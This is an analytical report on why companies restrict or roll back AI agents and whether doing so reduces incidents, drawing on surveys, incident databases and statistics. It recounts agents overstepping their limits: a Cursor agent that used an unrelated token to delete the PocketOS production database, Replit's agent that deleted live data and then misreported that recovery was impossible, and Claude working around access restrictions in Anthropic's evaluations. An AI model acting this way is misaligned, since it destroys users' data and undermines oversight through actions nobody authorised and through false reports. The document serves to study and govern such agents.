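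The main drawbacks of a gate are delay and labour. A customer who complains on Friday evening may wait until Monday for a refund that used to take seconds. If the shop handles 200 refunds a day and a clerk takes a minute to review each, approval takes three hours and 20 minutes a day. Suppose two of the 200 are wrong. If the clerk catches half of the bad refunds, the gate stops one a day. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it stops about one every four days, which works out to some 12 hours of review for each bad refund stopped.

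Access limits take less work per refund but need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing (running an agent's commands in an isolated environment) safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If the shop starts selling €80 toasters, someone has to raise the refund cap or the clerks will have to handle every toaster refund.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

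The 13.6% refusal rate comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked them to approve commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

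The testers had less to lose than someone guarding their own database, so the owner of a real system might do better. But the danger was also more obvious than it often is in practice. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people do read requests that are rare and that they have an opinion about. But they may be rejecting plans only because they wanted something different.

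Anthropic responded by reducing human approval. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and would have allowed six that testers stopped. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, which gives the agent more autonomy even if the agent does less damage.

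Anthropic sells the product and published the study to support the new default. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence from real use is weaker than the experimental evidence because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

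Approval gates also fail when the software doesn't show them. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* that a February 2026 version ran commands that discard work, although they were not on the list of commands allowed to run without approval. In another forum thread, *Run mode not respected*, Cursor's staff admitted that a pre-ticked box on a single approval could switch all of the user's settings to a mode with fewer prompts.

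### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database that the company's customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

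The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also authorised every other operation in the company's Railway account.

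The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, and Railway immediately deleted the volume containing the production data, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. Railway stored each volume's backups in the same volume, so those were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

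When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user requests them. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An account that a model writes afterwards is poor evidence of why it acted, but this one supports Crane's statement that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules covered the situation. The agent had rules against the deletion and enough access to carry it out anyway. In Uppala's experiment, that combination proved unreliable.

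More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered, but on 27 April Crane announced that it had been, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere.

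### What PocketOS, Railway and Cursor changed

PocketOS has announced no new limit on its agent. Crane's post says the company restored a backup, called lawyers and plans to document everything. It advises other Railway customers to check what their tokens can do, but mentions no approval gate or narrower credentials at PocketOS. The company may well have revoked the token, since that would be an obvious step.

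Railway changed its API so that every deletion made through it can be undone for 48 hours. Its website already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but API requests took effect at once. Railway now also delays deleting the backups. An agent with the same token could still request a deletion without anyone's approval, but it could no longer destroy the data immediately. On Safin and Balta's scale of action scope, deleting a volume has moved from level 5, hard to undo, to level 4. The change applies equally to people and ordinary scripts.

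An undo period helps only if someone notices in time. It would have protected PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Typing DELETE into a box would not meet that condition, because an agent can easily do it if the API requires it.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers and that customers have been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious. Railway has promised to review that process.

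Both can be partly right. The tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in where they work, whereas Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of operation. A token that worked only in the staging environment would presumably have protected the production data. But PocketOS needed a token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest token on the list might have been able to delete the production volume.

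Railway also recommends its MCP server, where the user chooses which workspaces and projects an agent can reach and no token is left on disk. Abdelwahab claims that with the server's predefined tools "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is overstated, because the PocketOS agent would still have had a shell and the file containing the old token.

Cursor's main change to approvals after the incident gave agents more autonomy. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a mode called Auto-review, which immediately runs commands on the user's approved list and runs others in a sandbox when possible. The rest go to a classifier, which allows the command, has the agent try something else, or asks the user. Auto-review was the default by 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation. The documentation now warns that the approved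 list and the classifier are best-effort protections, not hard security boundaries.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak's explanation of Cursor's design, doesn't mention PocketOS. They give the same reason for the design as Anthropic, that people stop reading prompts they see too often. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Some business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked, so the new mode interrupts people less. Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers and on invented cases, such as an agent touching production data, but has not published the share of dangerous actions the classifier catches.

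Auto-review would have had a fair chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that a sandboxed command can read files across the computer but cannot use the network. The agent could therefore have found the token, but it would have had to leave the sandbox to send its request to Railway. Unless PocketOS had approved such commands in advance, the classifier would then have compared the deletion with what the user had asked for. However, the sandbox was available before April, and Crane doesn't say which mode PocketOS was using.

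### Replit and Amazon

Nine months earlier, Replit had a very similar incident and responded by separating databases. Replit sells a tool for building and running applications by instructing an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was using it when the agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

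Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began giving every application separate databases for development and live use. Before the change, an agent working on an unfinished feature could alter live records. Afterwards, it could freely change the development database but could not reach the live one from there. This narrowed the agent's action scope without adding any approvals. Masad also promised a planning mode in which the agent would discuss changes without making them, which would lower its autonomy only for users who chose it.

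The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that, after several outages in its online shop, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed the paper's account of the cause, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal page.

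If Amazon is right, these outages are weak evidence about the autonomy of agents, because a person made the decisive change. The sign-off would then constrain engineers more than agents. It would lower an agent's autonomy only where one engineer's approval had been enough to put the agent's work into production. Business Insider described a broader measure that, for 90 days, required two reviewers for changes to the most important retail systems.

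The Financial Times reported in February that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes in December 2025, and that it had deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role that gave the engineer involved wider permissions than intended, and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It still began requiring peer review for access to production.

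### Anthropic's internal evaluations

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live web in October 2026. The restriction applied to testing, and customers' agents kept their internet access. It is included here because the models were acting on real websites with real owners.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the behaviour that prompted the changes. During tests and internal work, Claude had sometimes done more on outside systems than its task permitted or worked around restrictions on its access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company found minimal real-world impact and rated the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in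 July and September.

The first of those earlier incidents went unnoticed for about three months. It dated from April, according to Anthropic, which began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards by 1 September. The safeguards include tighter access to systems, a block on most outbound internet traffic, and a monitor that ends a task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, according to Fortune (2026).

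The October cut went further. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that it covers all evaluations and will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. A model under test could previously reach live websites if the test allowed it, but now it cannot reach any, however it behaves. This makes the tests less realistic, so they reveal less about how a model will behave on the live web. As reported, the cut also does not cover internal use, where some of the behaviour occurred.

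### Whether the agent or its permissions were at fault

In each of these cases, the company that controlled the access imposed the new limit, not an individual who had been using the agent.

| Limit | Who decided | How soon | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's 48-hour undo period | The cloud host | Within days of the deletion | Standing rule for all users |
| Replit's separate databases | The toolmaker | Announced within days | Standing design |
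| Amazon's extra review of retail changes | Senior management | Within days of the last outage | 90 days for the most important systems |
| Anthropic's cut-off for evaluations | The model's developer | 11 weeks after its July halt | Until it can guarantee control |

In all three incidents, the permissions were unsafe before an agent used them, because a careless person or a faulty script with the same access could have done the same damage. At PocketOS, Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from an automated deployment program, and a typo in such a program could have erased the same volume and its backups. Replit's shared database would have been a hazard for any new developer, and Amazon says much the same about its misconfigured role.

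But the permissions don't explain why the PocketOS agent went looking for a token. A contractor who ran into a credential problem in a test environment would normally ask someone, and would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a password and use it to delete a volume. Abdelwahab similarly argues that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop, while an agent tends to carry on.

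Agents also act more often than people, so they are likely to find a dangerous permission sooner. Suppose one command in 100,000 would cause a disaster, whoever issues it. A developer who types 50 commands a day would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to issue 100,000. A group of agents issuing 5,000 a day would take 20 days. A company could have an unsafe token for years without harm and then lose its database in the first month of using agents, even if the agents were no more careless than its staff.

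Anthropic's incidents are harder to attribute to permissions. In some, a test environment had internet access by mistake. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by Anthropic, acknowledges that in one incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. The model still took actions nobody had authorised. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company blamed both its own operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

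Some harmful actions need no unusual permission. At Anthropic, for example, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Most employees with a browser could do the same, and few companies would call their access unsafe. The classifier blocked the attempt and triggered a prompt for the user to decide what to do. Narrower credentials for the internal drive would not have helped, and neither would an undo period, because someone might have copied the report before anyone took it down. The company would have had to block the public site or check the action before it ran.

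## What surveys say about how often agents are withdrawn

The companies in these cases either described their changes publicly or had an incident that reached the press. Many companies that restrict an agent probably do so without any publicity, so the cases can't show how common downgrades are. Three sources from 2026 give related figures, though none counts downgrades specifically: a survey by Sinch, a series of reader surveys by VentureBeat and a forecast by the research firm Gartner.

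### Sinch's 74%

Sinch is a Stockholm company that sells communications infrastructure to businesses. In May, it announced that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent for customer communications because of a "governance failure" (Sinch, 2026). The rate was 81% among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature, and Sinch attributes this higher rate to better monitoring.

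The respondents were 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries, according to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). They answered in January. All were responsible for how an organisation with at least 1,000 employees used AI to communicate with customers. An outside panel recruited them, and the survey excluded organisations that neither used AI for this purpose nor planned to.

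News outlets reported the 74% as a share of all companies. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* refers to "three-quarters of companies", and Customer Experience Dive refers to three-quarters of enterprises. The press release's wording suggested this, but the full report, Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), gives the figure as the average "among organizations that reached production".

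The survey's other numbers fit better if the 74% is a share of organisations with live agents rather than of all respondents. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that only 62% of respondents had an agent in live use. If the 74% covered everyone, at least 12% of organisations must have withdrawn an agent and had none running. In Mexico, that group would be at least 36%, since the report's Latin American edition gives 49% with live agents and 85% with a rollback. This is possible but unlikely. If the 74% covers only organisations with live agents, it amounts to about 46% of all organisations surveyed.

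The narrower base may leave out companies that had abandoned their only agent. The 74% would exclude them if Sinch counted only organisations with an agent live in January, but the published method doesn't explain how Sinch classified such companies.

The figure also counts companies, not agents, and includes any company that has ever had a rollback. The average deployment covers 3.3 channels, such as web chat, email and WhatsApp. If a company ran a separate agent on each channel, and each agent had an independent one-in-three chance of a rollback, 74% of such companies would report at least one. With 13 agents per company, a one-in-ten chance per agent would give about the same result. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026), an article that Sinch produced, wrongly applies the figure to individual chatbots. It says that the chatbot handling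 a reader's request has a better-than-even chance of having gone offline and restarted.

Reported rates also vary by role. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. Sinch concludes that business leaders often don't hear about rollbacks. The two groups may also define "rollback" differently, since an engineer might count an hour's return to an older version and a marketing director might not. The nine-point gap is about half the gap between the lowest industry rate, 66% in technology, and the highest, 85% in professional services.

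Sinch says it had no part in recruiting respondents and did not direct the findings, but its interpretation favours its own products. On the cover of the Latin American edition, Sinch tells readers that the problem is their communications infrastructure, not their AI. The main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But Sinch found that confident organisations had about as many rollbacks as the rest, so the correlation doesn't show that better infrastructure prevents rollbacks.

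### What "rolled back or shut down" can mean

The shop's manager could truthfully answer yes to Sinch's question in three different situations. In the first, the shop changes its agent's instructions, the agent starts telling customers they have 60 days to return goods instead of 30, and the shop restores the old instructions the next day. This is a brief reversal, because the agent can again decide and do exactly what it could before the change. In the second, the shop downgrades the agent by removing its refund tool but keeps it running. In the third, the shop abandons the agent by switching it off for good and giving the work back to clerks.

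Sinch gives no breakdown of the rollbacks, but many were probably short. Its article for Stacker describes agents that went offline and restarted. In the survey, 35% said the main consequence of an agent's failure was extra work for human support staff, and Sinch writes that this extra work ends when the agent comes back online. About 98% of the organisations were also increasing their investment in AI communications.

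Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that the high rollback rate was almost a positive, because companies discover only in live use what they need to adjust, such as an agent's training data or the tools it can access. Removing a tool could lower the agent's autonomy, but correcting its training data would not.

### The reasons companies gave

In Sinch's chart, the reasons for a rollback were data leakage (31%), false output or brand risk (22%), lack of auditability (16%) and other governance reasons (4%). Another 24% reported no rollback and 2% didn't know. These figures add up to about 100%, so each respondent seems to have chosen one answer, and the percentages are shares of everyone who answered. The table also shows each reason as a share of the companies that reported a rollback, alongside the most similar named cases.

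| Reason | Share of all answers | Share of companies with a rollback | Closest named case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal or customer data | 31% | 42% | None; Google warned of data leaving Workspace but cited no incident |
| False output or brand risk | 22% | 30% | Salesforce's service agent recommended competitors' software |
| Lack of auditability | 16% | 22% | Parcha's engineers struggled to trace wrong verdicts |
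| Other governance reason | 4% | 5% | Possibly the deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS |

An earlier copy of Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) has slightly different numbers, but their order is the same. Sinch misreads its own chart when it writes that companies can't fully diagnose 16% of rollbacks. The share among companies that rolled back an agent is closer to 22%, and some of those companies may have withdrawn an agent before anything went wrong, because it kept inadequate records.

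Data exposure is the most common reason in the survey, yet it is almost absent from the named cases. Companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to keep a leak quiet, but customers notice at once when a database disappears. The agents also did different work. Sinch asked only about customer communications, where agents routinely handle personal details, while several of the named agents wrote code or managed servers.

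Sinch's question covered only governance failures. Vivint, Parcha and Lindy all had trouble with models that skipped steps, and Perplexity complained about tokens and authentication. A company with one of these problems would have had to choose "other" or answer no, so the survey can't show whether leaks cause more withdrawals than skipped steps do.

### VentureBeat's readers in July and August

The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers more directly about human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes on*, reports that in July, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56% did. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to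 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Within that smaller group, 32% already allowed some unreviewed changes and 24% were building towards it, for a total of 56%. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on that total would be about nine percentage points either way.

VentureBeat surveyed readers and panel members who chose to take part, so its samples were not random. Different groups answered in July and August, so nobody can track a particular company from one month to the next. Plumb calls the rise to 42% statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for who chose to answer.

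The mix of respondents changed in at least one way, with final decision-makers on AI purchases rising from 44% of the July sample to 53% of the August one. This probably didn't cause the fall, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in July, when 88% of them allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. If neither group's views had changed, the extra decision-makers would have raised the overall figure to roughly 77%. But the figure among decision-makers fell to 61%.

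The samples may still have differed in ways that VentureBeat didn't measure. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, much faster than large companies usually adopt software. The July figure may also have been unusually high. In the June survey, according to an excerpt in Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, though that may be a share of a different group of respondents.

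A real fall would not necessarily mean that companies had reduced their agents' autonomy. The 75% and the 56% both combine current practice with plans, and a company that drops a plan to remove an approval gate does not change its agent's autonomy. The 42% may also include many companies whose agents have always needed approval.

It is also unclear whether respondents had in mind changes made by agents or changes to the agents. Plumb writes about agents deploying code or system changes, but the June text refers to deploying "agent changes", which could mean new versions of the agents. In the shop, a rule about new versions would determine whether a manager must approve an updated refund agent before it goes live. It wouldn't affect whether the agent needs a clerk's approval for each refund.

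In the July results, companies that had relied on a misleading evaluation were the most likely to remove human review, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. This suggests that failures don't always lead companies to bring people back, but the companies that automate most may have both more failures and more plans to remove reviewers. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer within the past year.

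### Gartner's forecast

In May, Gartner (2026) predicted that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. The announcement includes no survey or calculation to support this forecast. Gartner also sells advice on managing such agents.

The word "demote" describes lowering an agent's autonomy more closely than anything in the two surveys. Gartner divides agents into four levels: those that only read information, advise, act with approval, or act alone. The shop would demote its agent from the fourth level to the third if it required a clerk to approve every refund. But the 40% also includes agents that companies shut down, and Gartner doesn't give separate figures.

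In June 2025, Gartner made a different prediction, that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. An article from Loyola University Chicago cites it. The two predictions are easy to confuse because their numbers are similar, but a cancelled project may never have reached a customer, so there may have been no deployed agent to downgrade.

Gartner's forecast also gives a reason to doubt that most of the rollbacks in Sinch's survey lasted. By January, about 46% of the organisations Sinch surveyed had already reported one. Four months later, Gartner predicted that the rate of demotion or decommissioning would reach 40%. The two companies may be describing different populations, and either number could be wrong, but the figures are easier to reconcile if many of Sinch's respondents counted agents that soon returned unchanged.

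### Changes that none of the figures counts

None of these surveys' figures would capture a switch from MCP to a command line. Sinch asked only about governance failures, and Perplexity's reported reasons for leaving MCP did not include one. VentureBeat asked about human review, which a new tool interface need not affect. An agent's level on Gartner's scale could also stay the same after the switch.

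Surveys would also mostly miss fixed workflows, even though these can take far more decisions away from a model. Neither Parcha nor Lindy described its rebuild as a response to a governance failure. Vivint kept its agent in service when it added the survey triggers, so a manager there would have had little reason to report a rollback. Gartner's scale misses fixed workflows too, as the older autonomy scales do.

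Researchers could count these changes by asking survey respondents what an agent could decide and do without approval on two dates a year apart. The answers would also distinguish the shop's one-day return to its old instructions from the permanent loss of its refund tool.

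## Whether the changes reduced errors and incidents

Surveys can show how many companies withdrew an agent, but not whether the withdrawals prevented any harm. For downgrades of deployed agents, there appears to be no published staged rollout, A/B test (a trial that randomly assigns work to the old or new version) or before-and-after incident count from 2025 or 2026. The available evidence is a few error rates, some cost savings and many general statements.

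### The number a team would need

To know whether a downgrade worked, a team needs the number of incidents per run before and after it. A run is one task from start to finish. The comparison is fair only if the tasks and the model stayed much the same and people noticed the same share of incidents in both periods.

If the shop caps its agent's refunds at €50, the agent's error rate may fall simply because clerks now handle the larger and more complicated orders. To tell whether errors fell overall, the shop would have to count all refund requests and include the clerks' mistakes. If it also switched to a newer model that month, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

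Detection can even reverse the apparent result, because the shop sees only the errors that somebody notices:

observed rate = actual rate × share noticed

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 refunds are wrong and the shop notices half of them, so it records five. It then moves the identity check into code and starts auditing refunds. Now six in 1,000 are wrong, but the audit finds 90% of them, so the shop records 5.4. Recorded errors rise slightly even though actual errors fall by 40%.

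A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when the two periods are measured differently. *AgentEval* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents step by step, reports that the median time to deal with a failure fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes with the tool. The first figure comes from 12 engineers' recollections of 47 incidents and includes time spent communicating, while the second comes from system logs of 156 events. The tool may well have saved a lot of time, but part of the drop probably comes from the change in how time was measured.

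Results also vary when the system stays the same. In *DeltaSelect* (2026), a study of coding agents, one workflow scored 23.15% and then 27.49% when the researchers repeated it unaltered. A team that had made a small change between the two runs could easily have credited that change with the gain of about four points.

### An ordinary month after a bad one

Teams usually restrict an agent after something has gone wrong, so the next month is likely to look better even if the restriction does nothing. Suppose the shop's agent causes two incidents a month on average, at a steady rate and independently of each other. The monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or more is

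1 − e<sup>−2</sup>(1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 1 − 7e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 5.3%

If a team averages two incidents a month, and they occur independently at a steady rate, it will have five or more in about one month in 19. The chance of at least one such month in a year is 48%. If the team adds an approval gate after a month with five incidents, it should expect two the next month even if the gate does nothing. That apparent 60% improvement would be regression to the mean.

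The shop can reduce the problem by comparing longer periods and leaving out the month that prompted the change, but the numbers may still be too small to show whether the gate worked. If the gate halves the rate, the shop should expect about 12 incidents in the six months before and six in the six months after. But if the gate had no effect and 18 incidents fell at random across the two periods, the later one would still have six or fewer about 12% of the time. A better test is to send a random half of the requests through the gate and compare the two halves over the same weeks, so that a bad month affects both equally.

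Companies that acted after one deleted database had even less evidence, because a single event is a poor basis for estimating the incident rate before the change.

### How many clean runs are enough

A long period without incidents is reassuring only if it contains enough runs. If an agent causes an incident in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a rate of 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the shop needs that chance to be below 5%:

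(1 − 0.0002)<sup>*n*</sup> < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998 ≈ 15,000

At 200 refunds a day, that takes 75 days with no incidents. If one incident occurs, it takes about 23,700 runs, or nearly four months.

Common errors are much easier to study. The shop could rule out an error rate of 1% with about 300 clean refunds, which would take a day and a half. Teams whose agents often skipped a step could have measured the effect of a fix within days, while a team worried about a deleted database might need months or years.

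The same calculation applies to the tests some companies use before they change an agent. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system for running cloud networks that gradually turns an agent's repeated solutions into code. By default, a procedure can move from the agent to a mixed design after 10 successful runs, then to pure code after 50 more. Ten successful runs rule out only failure rates above 26%, and 50 rule out rates above 6%. The new version must also pass automatic tests, and a person reviews the final code.

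*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an earlier paper on the same platform, reports "zero critical incidents". How low the true incident rate is likely to be depends on the number of runs. If there were 1,000, a rate as high as 3 in 1,000 would still be plausible, while 100,000 runs would lower that limit to 3 in 100,000. The platform handles tens of thousands of network faults a month, so there may have been many runs, but only those in which the agent changed something put the network at risk.

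### What the named cases offer

Rexera's error rates are the only ones published from both before and after a change that may have lowered an agent's autonomy. Microsoft's network system is the closest example of converting a live system in stages. At launch, the agent handled essentially every fault. Eight months later, fixed code handled about 45% of the runs, a mixed design about 30%, and the agent the remaining quarter. Cost per fault fell by more than 70% while the number of faults roughly doubled, so total cost fell by about 40% or more.

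The effect on errors is less clear. Malik reports that unnecessary repairs stayed below 5%, but gives no separate figure for the launch period. The argument that the system became safer depends mainly on code being easier to reproduce and check in advance. The conversion left fewer decisions to the model, but it also removed some human control. A person had to approve the agent's changes to the network, whereas the coded procedures rely on built-in checks instead of approval.

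Meta narrowed the tools of an agent that helps its staff analyse A/B tests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent originally wrote Python code to reach whatever service it needed. This was slow and used many tokens, and badly formed requests failed only once they ran. The agent now mostly uses command-line tools that accept fixed inputs and reject invalid requests before running them, though it can still write Python for unusual analyses. Unlike giving an agent an open shell, this move to the command line reduced what the agent could easily do.

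Daley and colleagues give no error counts for that change. In a controlled comparison of two ways of writing reports, they found that a compulsory template made matching sections more alike from one run to the next, but consistent reports can still be wrong. They consider their best evidence to be from a question-and-answer forum, where the agent worked without a template and the share of correct answers "dropped meaningfully". But forum questions may be harder than the agent's usual work, so the missing template may not explain the whole drop.

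The table sorts the cases by the evidence their owners or observers have published.

| Evidence | Cases | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for both versions | Rexera | Proof that the models and transactions were comparable, and that both versions were in regular use |
| A measured gain in cost or consistency | Microsoft's network system, Meta's report templates | Error rates before the change |
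| A statement that reliability improved | Parcha, Lindy, Tunguz, Salesforce, Meta's command-line tools | Counts, or an explanation of how anyone measured the improvement |
| A change with no published result | Vivint, Perplexity, the Google Workspace CLI, Railway, Replit, Amazon, Anthropic's evaluations | Any figure from after the change |

A small study of a different kind of change shows that a better comparison is feasible. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) added rules to a working agent. The rules monitored the agent's sequence of actions and inserted a corrective prompt when it seemed stuck, for example when it kept alternating between planning and exploring. The model and system prompt stayed the same throughout the eight-day study. With the rules, the success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher and token use was 44% lower.

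Deng's totals imply about 12 failures in 101 runs before the rules and 14 in 246 runs after them. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about −1 to 13 percentage points, so the rules may have had no effect on success. The rules also didn't reduce the agent's autonomy, since it kept all its tools and could ignore the prompts. But a company with more traffic could, in a few days, collect similar data on a change that did reduce autonomy.

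Companies often release many changes together, which makes it harder to tell whether lowering an agent's autonomy reduced errors. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), about an AI system that improves search rankings, explains that the platform's live A/B tests cover a bundle of changes, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them. Likewise, a company that adds an approval gate and a new model in the same release can't attribute a drop in errors to either one.

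It is unclear whether Amazon's 90 days of extra review reduced outages. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measure as a large-scale experiment in restoring human checks, but there was no comparison group, and Amazon doesn't seem to have published the number of outages during or after it. It is also unclear which rules applied. An earlier press report said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they do not.

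### What 695 documented incidents can show

Public incident databases offer much larger samples than any of these cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two such databases and sorted them by autonomy. The low-autonomy group contained 453 incidents in which the user took part in each contribution the system made. The high-autonomy group contained 242 in which the system led the work and the user only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed very closely on this distinction.

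They found 12 types of failure, all of which occurred in both groups. The table shows six of them, with percentages calculated from the published counts. One incident can involve several types.

| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
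| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Nobody had a real chance to stop a visible failure | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| The system used permissions beyond their original purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Users came to depend on the system | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The same type of failure also took different forms at different levels of autonomy. For example, a low-autonomy image tool went beyond the request when a student asked for a more professional photograph and it lightened her skin, though she could discard the result. A high-autonomy agent went beyond the request when its user asked only where to find cheap eggs and it bought some, which had already spent the user's money.

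Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form failures take but not whether they occur. Their evidence supports the claim about form, but it can't show that failures are equally frequent at both levels of autonomy, because a change that prevented 90% of incidents could still leave a few of every type. They acknowledge that their counts describe the public record rather than how common each failure is in use.

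The two groups are also too broad to reveal many downgrades. A refund agent would be in the high group whether it pays without asking or waits for a clerk's approval, so adding that approval step would not change its group. The low group includes many chatbots and voice assistants that never ran as agents. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

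A bigger limitation is that the databases don't count runs that went well, so they can't show whether agents with approval gates have a lower incident rate. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents with approval gates and 20 without. If the gated agents completed four million runs and the others 200,000, the rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the gated agents' rate is a tenth of the others'. If the run counts were swapped, the same incident list would mean that the gated agents' rate was 40 times the others'.

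The list of incidents is incomplete too. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 relevant records in the two databases, and neither database includes failures that companies kept private.

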